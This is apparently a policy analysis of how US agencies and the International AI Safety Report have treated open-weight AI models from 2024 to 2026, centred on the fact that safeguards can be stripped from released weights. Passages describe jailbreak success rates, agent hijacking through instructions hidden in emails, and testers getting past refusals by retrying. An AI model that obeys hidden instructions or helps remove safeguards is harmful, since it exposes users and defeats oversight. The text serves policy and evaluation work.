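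NTIA concluded that open models' marginal risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was unclear. It did not know how much more an open model could tell people than a closed model or a search engine could, or how easily anyone could reduce the risk in each case. Information may also not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them. NTIA thought future models might pose more risk, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about weapons, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

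The marginal risk of cyberattacks was also unclear, and NTIA expected it to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. NTIA thought changing an open model might be more practical than bypassing a closed model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning on relevant data could help groups that carry out attacks regularly. But free hacking tools such as Metasploit already existed, and hackers might not want to spend time and money adapting AI models. NTIA thought the most significant near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people.

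NTIA was inconsistent about the one case of misuse it described here, which involved Llama 2 and stolen employee logins. It wrote in the main text that the model "may have helped" the attackers, but stated as fact in an endnote that the model had helped them design their tools.

NTIA used "unclear" to mean that it could not tell whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits overall, not that it thought the risks were low. It therefore recommended that the government monitor the models and not restrict them for the time being.

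NTIA was much more definite about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It found that open models increased the marginal risk over both closed models and older technology. Open models made such images cheap to produce in large numbers, while providers of closed models could more easily block requests. NTIA based this finding on harm that was already happening, and researchers had documented a significant increase in such material since open models appeared.

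Yet the models responsible were too small to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's main examples, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion. Under the report's conditions, a risk does not count as marginal if smaller models pose it equally. NTIA included this risk anyway, explaining that its discussion of harm to society had to extrapolate from models below the size threshold.

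## Why the NTIA recommended monitoring and not restriction

The NTIA accepted that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that nobody can recall the model after release. It still advised the government not to restrict the release of weights for the time being, mainly because little was known about how much additional harm a model without safeguards could cause.

### Three policy options

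NTIA compared three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

The government could restrict some models' weights by banning their wide distribution, controlling their export, or licensing the firms that get access to them. It could also require a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while watching for harm. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the web version of this part of the report, includes a comment on staged release from Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to publish weights only after a more controlled release had gone on long enough without substantial harm.

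The stated case for restriction was that it would make it harder for malicious people to adapt models, such as those trained on biological data, and for rival countries to build on American work. NTIA did not mention the removal of safeguards in that case, although the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had raised it in the consultation. CNAS (2024) also warned that new techniques might unlock a worrying ability in weights that can't be recalled after release, so a model that seems safe at release may not stay safe.

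NTIA gave more space to the drawbacks of restrictions. Restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to examine advanced models and would slow research, including research on safety. Talent and investment might move abroad. If other countries kept releasing similar models, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. A badly designed rule could also miss the harm entirely. For example, a size threshold would not cover the small models that people use to make child sexual abuse material. NTIA conceded that targeted restrictions might be less harmful than broad ones.

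Restricting weights also raised a constitutional problem. Some commenters, including Mozilla and the Abundance Institute, argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. NTIA cited an article by Rozenshtein that denies any such general right. NTIA expected a restriction based on something a model can do, such as evading human control, to face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

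Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and learn which risks were real, while the public kept the benefits of open models. But it would be expensive, and reporting requirements could burden small companies and expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that poor monitoring could spend public money without reducing the risks much.

Under the third option, the government could leave developers alone or favour open models through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and might help small businesses and academics, but the government would find it harder to understand new risks or prepare for them. NTIA wrote that if a model created a new biological or cyber threat, its users could range "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

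The NTIA recommended monitoring but kept parts of the other two options. The government could still restrict some future models, and in the meantime it would support openness, possibly with subsidies.

### From removable safeguards to no restriction

NTIA's main argument was that there was too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate in July 2024 or that they never would be. Safeguards were easy to remove, but this could not settle whether to restrict open-weight models while the marginal risk remained mostly unclear.

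Because the evidence was so uncertain, the result depended on which side had to prove its case, and NTIA put that burden on the side that wanted restriction. It wrote that the government should consider intervening once a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits, and that limits on access should require significant evidence of risk. Elsewhere in the same chapter, NTIA required only that the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits, which sounds like a lower bar, and it did not explain the difference.

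NTIA also argued that banning the release of some or all weights would cut off the evidence the government needed. The argument has some merit, since researchers were able to remove the safeguards from Llama 2 because Meta had published the weights. But a developer can also give weights only to vetted researchers, an arrangement known as structured access, which NTIA discussed in the same report. The argument is therefore stronger against a general ban than against holding back one unusually capable model until outsiders have tested it.

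The last argument was that the best place to stop a harm is often somewhere other than the model. If a model helps people make dangerous objects, the government can restrict the materials. Online platforms can moderate abusive images, email providers can improve their phishing filters, and the owners of datasets about weapons can limit who sees them. These measures work equally well whether or not someone has removed the model's safeguards.

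How much safeguards outside the model help depends on the harm. A person who wants to build a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment, which gives suppliers a chance to refuse. A hacker needs no such supplies, so the targets have to defend themselves. Moderation can limit the spread of an abusive image but cannot stop someone from making it at home.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA divided the monitoring into three steps, starting with collecting evidence. The government would standardise tests and audits, and could require audits of some closed models where it had the authority. NTIA was especially interested in closed models that were ahead of the open ones, because they indicate what open models will be able to do later. The government would also decide which models should be tested before their weights became public, and publish the results where possible. For each risk,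 officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses.

The second step was to evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. NTIA listed factors to consider besides a model's size, including its training data, number of users, and results on particular tasks.

The third step was to act if a model crossed a threshold. The strongest measure would keep the model from the public. A milder one would let people use it only as a hosted service. The government could also bar platforms from carrying restricted weights. NTIA suggested that existing export law might authorize some of these measures, but did not examine the legal questions in detail.

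All of this required staff and expertise that the government lacked. The NTIA said that the United States could not yet monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, so its recommendation included building that capacity.

NTIA gave safeguards little attention in these steps. It called it important to prioritise research into technical and non-technical ways of reducing the risks of open weights, and proposed supporting that research with grants or access to computing. Its one specific example was research into explaining how models work. NTIA did not ask for tamper resistance in its recommendations, either as a research goal or as a condition of release, although an endnote elsewhere in the report cites the early work on it by Henderson and colleagues. NTIA also did not ask evaluators to test models with their safeguards removed.

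### The policymaking runway

NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new capability's arrival in leading closed models and in open-weight ones. Suppose a leading closed model becomes able to find serious software flaws in January, and open models usually catch up nine months later. The government has until about October to decide whether to restrict the release of such models, and software companies have the same time to fix the flaws. After that, NTIA warned, it may be impossible to remove the capability completely from the open models in circulation.

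The time before open models gain a dangerous ability would matter less if safeguards held, because people who downloaded a model with that ability would still be unable to use it. But people have removed the safeguards from some large models within days of release, so anyone with suitable hardware could use a dangerous ability soon after it appears in an open model.

Commenters in 2024 gave NTIA several estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to put the gap at around 1.5 years. Unlearn.AI thought open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's closed models. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was closing, from about 28 months in an early case to about eight between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Others doubted that anyone could give a useful general figure. EleutherAI pointed out that progress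 in open models depends on funding, which a few rich backers can withdraw at any time. NTIA put these estimates in an endnote and wrote in the main text only that open models would probably catch up "within months or years".

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how far open models trail the frontier in hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

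The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws in websites and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February 2026. The upper figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because its tests include fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

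The drop from the 2024 estimates to AISI's four to seven months does not compare like with like, because most of the commenters were writing about general performance and AISI tested only hacking. AISI's own earlier figure is a better guide to the trend. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. But the result depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

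Open models may also take longer to match the newest abilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will match them. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that July, it performed well below the latest closed models.

Even ten months is a short time for a government to put a restriction in place. NTIA took nine months to get from the executive order to a published report, and it didn't have to write a new rule or defend one in court. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without the safeguards. Defenders can start immediately, but a restriction has to be in force before the gap closes.

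AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals by retrying a few times.

### The decision matrix

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how officials might turn evidence into a decision. The example is a template, and NTIA did not propose its thresholds for actual use. It considers the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon. Officials would rate this risk by how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and by how hard the materials are to get. Evaluators could begin by testing leading models as an attacker would, while subject experts judged how much the answers helped.

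The two ratings lead to a cell in a grid, which lists the options the agency should consider:

- Option 0: do nothing.
- Option 1: restrict open model weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models.
- Option 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- Option 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain types of data, such as biological data.

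| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

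If a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions, and only someone with a relevant doctorate could make the weapon with the model's help, the grid gives option 2, and the agency would consider restricting the materials. If a hobbyist could make the weapon from the same materials with the model's help, the grid gives options 1, 2 or 3, so restricting the weights is one of the choices.

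The result depends heavily on how evaluators test the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that they test a new model before release with its safeguards in place. It refuses direct questions about the weapon, so only a specialist who knows which harmless-looking questions to ask and how to combine the answers gets any use out of it. The evaluators choose the doctorate column, and the agency restricts the materials. The developer then publishes the weights, someone removes the refusals, and the model guides a hobbyist through the whole process. The evaluators should have chosen the hobbyist column. By the time anyone notices, restricting the weights can do little because people already have them.

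The same mistake would be worse for heavily regulated materials, where the doctorate column gives option 0 and the hobbyist column gives only option 1. Officials would do nothing about a model whose weights they should have restricted under the grid.

Refusals can badly distort a test, as they did when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology before and after removing its refusals. CAISI now warns readers of its GLM-5.2 results that it tested the model's safeguards only against jailbreaks by prompt, and that people who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards however well the model does on those tests. NTIA's template has no such warning and no instruction to test a model with its safeguards removed, although the executive order's definition of a dual-use model already applied regardless of safeguards.

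The grid also offers less choice for open-weight models than it seems to, because option 3 applies only to closed models. Where the grid lists "1, 2 or 3", the only options for an open-weight model are restricting the weights or restricting the materials, and once the weights are released, only the materials can still be restricted.

### Waiting for proof

The main objection to NTIA's approach is that proof of danger may arrive only after a release that nobody can undo. NTIA conceded this twice in the report and proposed watching closed models for early signs of danger. This works only if a closed model reaches the dangerous ability first, officials find out what it can do without its refusals, and they act before an open model catches up. Otherwise, restriction comes too late to help.

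*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reverses NTIA's burden of proof. It proposes several tiers of access, with models opened only when there is credible evidence that their risks "can be effectively mitigated". When the evidence is unclear, as NTIA found it to be for weapons and cyberattacks, this rule would stop a developer from publishing a model that NTIA's rule would allow. No developer can yet show that refusals will survive a determined attempt to remove them, so for a very capable model the stricter rule could amount to a ban. A developer might have to show instead that the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether.

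Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that a government should not give up known benefits to prevent harms that nobody has demonstrated. When the report came out, Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that many of the arguments for restricting open models lacked concrete evidence and that restriction could mean a significant loss. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, thought the evidence was much clearer for the benefits than for new risks. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute welcomed the report's attention to the benefits of open models for public safety, competition and research. In the consultation, the software company Databricks had gone further and argued for allowing open weights even for the most advanced models.

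This reply is convincing for a model no more capable than those already public, but much less so for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model trained on material such as the virology literature would help someone develop a biological weapon. A lack of evidence is not very reassuring if nobody has looked for the risk. NTIA seems to have understood this, since much of its plan consists of ways to gather evidence.

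The argument has continued in much the same form. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August 2026 grants that modified models are hard to trace or reverse, but opposes a ban because defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. It adds that relying only on closed models is not safe either, since people can breach or misuse them too. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also argues against a ban, because it would leave the world's open models to China. Unlike NTIA, Hedlin asks for safeguards that are hard to remove. Under Hedlin's proposal, the government would promise to buy open models that meet set criteria for safety and performance, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. At present, developers probably could not meet a strict criterion for tamper resistance.

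### The claim that no model helped with weapons

The NTIA claimed that no current model gave any help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could find on the internet, which made its caution about restriction easier to defend. The claim was poorly supported but may have been true of the models available in July 2024.

That assumption did not stay safe for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) reports that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This does not prove that the models would have helped. But the developers knew the most about their own models, and they were no longer willing to say what NTIA had said a year earlier.

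AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Help with a failed experiment is hard to get from a search engine, which cannot respond to the details of that experiment. However, these results do not show that a beginner with the model could make a weapon.

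The pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism is the most direct check on NTIA's claim because it also used the internet as its baseline. More than half of the models it tested gave at least one answer about such weapons that went beyond a web search. However, the study was small, included explosives, which NTIA's claim did not cover, and measured only the answers, not what anyone did with them. For open models, some evidence supports NTIA's claim: even the altered gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's "High" level for biology.

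NTIA had allowed for this kind of change, since it wrote only about current models and expected that later ones might pose more risk. That the claim no longer holds does not refute the recommendation to monitor, but it removes the main reason for thinking that stripped safeguards were harmless where weapons were concerned. AISI puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If the gap is the same in biology, which nobody has established, open-weight models would have matched the closed models of 2025 at some point in 2026. Unlike the developers of those closed models, the developer of an open-weight model cannot keep extra safeguards switched on.

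## US federal guidance, testing and model review since the NTIA report

NTIA asked the government to gather evidence about open models, judge it against set thresholds and be ready to act. Federal testing has since grown. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, and in 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of the most capable American models before release. But in the evaluations it published up to July 2026, CAISI reported no tests of models with their safeguards removed, and the White House review reportedly does not cover open-weight models from American companies.

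### NIST's first draft for developers

In July 2024, the same month as NTIA's report, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers. The institute was part of NIST, which, like NTIA, is in the Commerce Department. The document is also known by its NIST number, AI 800-1.

The institute advised developers to widen access to a model, including by releasing its weights, only when they were managing the risk of misuse adequately. Each developer would decide how much risk was acceptable. The institute did not tell developers outright to assume that people will remove the safeguards, but several of its recommendations lead to that assumption:

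- Work out what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools, and allow for attackers who try harder than the testers did.
- Have a red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, try to get past the safeguards. Consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights.
- Get reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.
- Consider leaving a margin of safety, because people may find new ways around the safeguards after release.

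Suppose a model contains a lot of information about weapons but refuses to discuss them. A red team that can only send prompts fails to get past the refusals in a month, while a team with the weights removes the refusals in an afternoon. A developer following these recommendations could offer the model through an API, but before releasing the weights it would have to assess whether the risk would be acceptable without the refusals.

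The institute warned that once weights are widely available, the options for preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited". Its examples of safeguards included training that makes it harder for later fine-tuning to remove protections, and it cited the early work by Henderson and colleagues. NTIA had left tamper resistance out of its recommendations. The institute did not specify how much resistance would be enough, and it acknowledged that methods for evaluating safeguards were still at an early stage.

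Some in the industry thought the draft paid too little attention to the differences between open and closed models. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the risk of misuse depends on how open a model is and who can access its weights. They wanted guidance for particular types of model and suggested using marginal risk to distinguish them.

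### The second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists among the changes a clearer emphasis on marginal risk and revisions meant to make the advice proportionate and useful for developers of open models. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations.

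The second draft's advice on releasing a model was milder. The institute no longer said that developers should release weights only when they were managing the risk adequately, and instead asked them to base the decision on the available safeguards and how well these work. The first draft's suggestions for a developer who could not manage the risk included modifying, delaying or cancelling the release, but the institute left cancelling out of the second. It also dropped a practice in which developers would decide in advance what level of risk they considered unacceptable.

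The advice on testing, by contrast, became better suited to open weights. The institute now listed fine-tuning as one way to get the best performance out of a model, and suggested testing the model both with and without its safeguards. NTIA's decision template had no such instruction. An evaluator who followed this advice would be much less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Two other additions concerned steps before and after the release of a model's weights. One was for developers to consider offering the model through an API first, to learn about its effects. The other was for developers of open models to keep a channel for reports of misuse and to work with hosting platforms against versions distributed to increase misuse. Those versions would include copies with their refusals removed.

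A developer that offers a model through an API before releasing its weights learns little about what the same users would do with the weights, because the model's refusals and filters still work and the developer can block the worst users. A few months of little misuse on the API could therefore give false reassurance unless the developer also tests an altered version of the model.

NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted in an article on Chinese AI that NIST has the authority to issue such guidelines but cannot make them binding.

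### The rescinded order and the AI Action Plan

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 five days after the second draft came out. The order had commissioned NTIA's report and contained the definition of a dual-use foundation model that both NTIA and the AI Safety Institute had relied on. The rescission did not cancel the report, which was only advice. The institute became CAISI in June 2025.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, strongly supports open-weight models. It describes them as valuable to start-ups, academic researchers, and businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. The plan leaves the decision to release a model's weights to the developer and gives the government the job of creating a supportive environment. It also directs NTIA, which a year earlier had recommended monitoring open models for danger, to help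 smaller businesses adopt them.

The plan's section on open models mentions that anyone can download and modify them, but treats this only as an advantage and does not discuss the removal of safeguards. This is consistent with NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights for now, but the section omits NTIA's condition that the government should watch for evidence that would justify a restriction.

The plan did direct CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It also directed CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, the spread of foreign systems, and any security weaknesses or foreign influence that came with those foreign systems.

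### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI's first evaluation under the plan, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the hidden instructions.

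These results matter to a company that wants to build a customer service chatbot on one of the models, because its customers can send only prompts. They matter much less for someone who has the weights and wants help with a crime. This is equally true of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, one of the four American models.

CAISI could have tested an altered model. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' APIs. But NIST's summary of the results has no figures for altered weights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A test of altered weights would not have supported that claim, since people can remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too.

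By July 2026, four more evaluations had followed. The hacking results in this table come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Results published | Tests of safeguards | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Jailbreaks by prompt, agent hijacking | V3.1 solved 40% of a set of hacking puzzles; GPT-5 solved 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None reported | 40% of the same puzzles |
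| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None reported | An estimated 32% of a harder set; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, agent hijacking | 39% of the harder set; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Whether the model refused hacking tasks | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 tasks; the most capable models managed 20 on average |

For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured general ability, censorship and adoption. In its first month, the model had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had in its first month. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) measured ability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. These evaluations help show how long the government has before open models gain a new ability, but they do not show what protection remains once the models have it.

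The assessment of GLM-5.2 examines safeguards in the most detail. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The model refused most of the requests in both cases, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws. The safeguards responded to openly malicious wording but did little to stop a user who simply gave the model an attack to build.

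CAISI stated that it had not tested any version of a model with its built-in safeguards removed, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Omitting such versions probably had little effect on the measurement of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, since the model had not refused the attack-building tasks. The omission leaves a larger gap for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the assessment cannot show how much a version without refusals would help someone make a weapon.

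When CAISI measured the models' abilities, it switched off the filters around American closed models but left the refusals inside every model in place. This is a reasonable way to compare models under similar conditions, but it is less suitable for predicting misuse of an open-weight model, whose users can also remove the refusals.

### A test before the weights came out

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI came closest to what NTIA had wanted, because the institutes tested the model before its weights were public. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The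 model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks that the institutes chose, so there were no refusals to remove for those tasks.

The trade site TechInformed reported that Moonshot then released the weights. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice of what the model could do. Under NTIA's scheme, such a test would inform a decision about whether to act. But no American agency had set a threshold for Kimi K3, and American officials had no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

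### The exemption for American open-weight models

Officials described the framework for reviews under Executive Order 14409 to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. That day, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Companies would submit these models voluntarily, and open-weight models from American developers, such as Nvidia, would be exempt.

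Ramkumar's article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore know about the exemption from press reports, not from an official text.

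Ramkumar presented the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. The framework already limits the review to state-of-the-art models, so the exemption makes a difference only if an American company develops an open-weight model that is among the best at hacking, which is when a review would be most useful. The exemption could also be defended on the grounds of marginal risk, because reviewing American open-weight models would take time and reveal little if they are well behind the best closed ones at hacking, but those weaker models would fall outside the review anyway.

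The government can test such a model before release if the company keeps it closed, but nobody outside the company has to test it before the weights are published. This exemption could give a company a reason to choose open release, though few would give away their most valuable product to avoid a voluntary test.

*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that open-weight models exempt from review at first might have to undergo it later if their abilities advanced sharply. A review after the weights were published could do little more than warn defenders, so officials would have to notice the advance before publication.

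The framework has another limit that affects closed models too. As Ramkumar described it, only skill in cybersecurity and hacking brings a model into the review, so a model that was exceptionally helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking could escape it. The wording is also vague enough that companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. Ramkumar's sources thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

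Much of the criticism has been about secrecy. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers may not need the rules now, but they would need to know what could end their exemption. Publication would also let outsiders check whether the exemption exists as journalists described it.

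Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, argued that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep similar models from malicious people elsewhere. This is a good argument against banning American open-weight models, since Chinese ones would remain, but a weaker one against a test lasting a few weeks, which would let the company fix problems while it still could.

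Hedlin, who opposes a ban, expects open-weight models to need different safety rules from closed ones. The exemption requires less of open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. A review designed around removability would require more of them. Evaluators would test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and would finish before the developer published the weights.

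In practice, the government now treats three groups of models differently. It can test leading American closed models before release. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models when it chooses to, usually after release. The review reportedly does not cover American open-weight models, although CAISI has used gpt-oss for comparison.

Congress has concentrated on the Chinese models. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. None of its five headline findings is about removing safeguards. The closest warns that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary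 evaluations may miss differences in how those models behave.

The Just Security article proposed a common standard, with tests that would apply equally to open and closed models, American and foreign, and cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks, agent hijacking and hidden backdoors. A model that passed would count as safe, but for open-weight models that conclusion would be unjustified unless the tests also covered altered weights. The Waterloo results suggest that few current models would pass such tests.

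### Export controls before and after publication

NTIA had suggested that existing export law might let the government control some weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied such a control to two closed models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, September 2026).

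The order was poorly targeted, since it cut off American customers as well. But it took effect quickly, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had already published the weights.

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points. Controls on the weights themselves have to apply before publication. A licence requirement could delay an American company's release while officials tested the model, including a version with its refusals removed. It would do little about a model that a Chinese company developed and published. To affect that model, the government would have to act much earlier, for instance by controlling the chips used to train it.

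## The International AI Safety Report on open weights, 2024 to 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* can only give governments an account of the evidence, whereas American officials can test a model or restrict its export. Between May 2024 and February 2026, the report went from barely discussing open models to giving them their own section. It also stated more firmly that people can remove these models' safeguards, and became more cautious about using marginal risk to decide how to respond.

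### Who writes the report and which governments take part

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The British government commissioned it and provides a secretariat through its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the project from the start and is ultimately responsible for the text. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

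More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept.

Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to submit evidence for the next one. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Meta and OpenAI, which have published open-weight models; Hugging Face, which hosts them; and Anthropic, whose models are closed. None of the main Chinese developers is listed as a reviewer, although the edition describes Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), reviewed the 2025 edition.

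The panel gives the report its international standing, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that its members gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. A country can therefore have a nominee on the panel without its government agreeing with the findings. Panel members could have their remaining disagreements printed in the interim edition, where Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, objected that the general tone was "excessively negative".

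The United States is not among the governments that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department, which includes NTIA and NIST, had been on the panel for the interim and 2025 editions. All the other countries on the 2025 panel remained, and the 2026 list has 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it.

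American researchers still helped write this edition, and American companies reviewed it, so the US government's absence from the panel probably affected the report's influence more than its content. That government decides how to test American models and whether to control their export, but it took no part in reviewing the evidence this time. China, whose companies publish many of the most used open-weight models, remained on the panel.

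### From a few sentences to a section of its own

The writers have discussed open models in four publications. An earlier update in 2025 dealt with capabilities and risks.

| Publication | Occasion | Where the writers discuss open models |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Short passages on deployment and on how quickly faults spread |
| First full report, January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Section 2.4, in the chapter on risks |
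| Second key update, November 2025 | Update between full reports | One passage in a review of technical safeguards |
| Second full report, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Section 3.4, in the chapter on risk management |

The interim edition described some models, including Llama 3, as "open-source". It stated twice that it was not assessing the overall advantages and disadvantages of such models. The contributors had about six months to produce it, and Bengio acknowledged that it left out many important issues or covered them only briefly. The edition stated that open release lets more people find a model's faults and that customised versions may not share the original's flaws, but that neither repairs nor customisation can prevent deliberate misuse.

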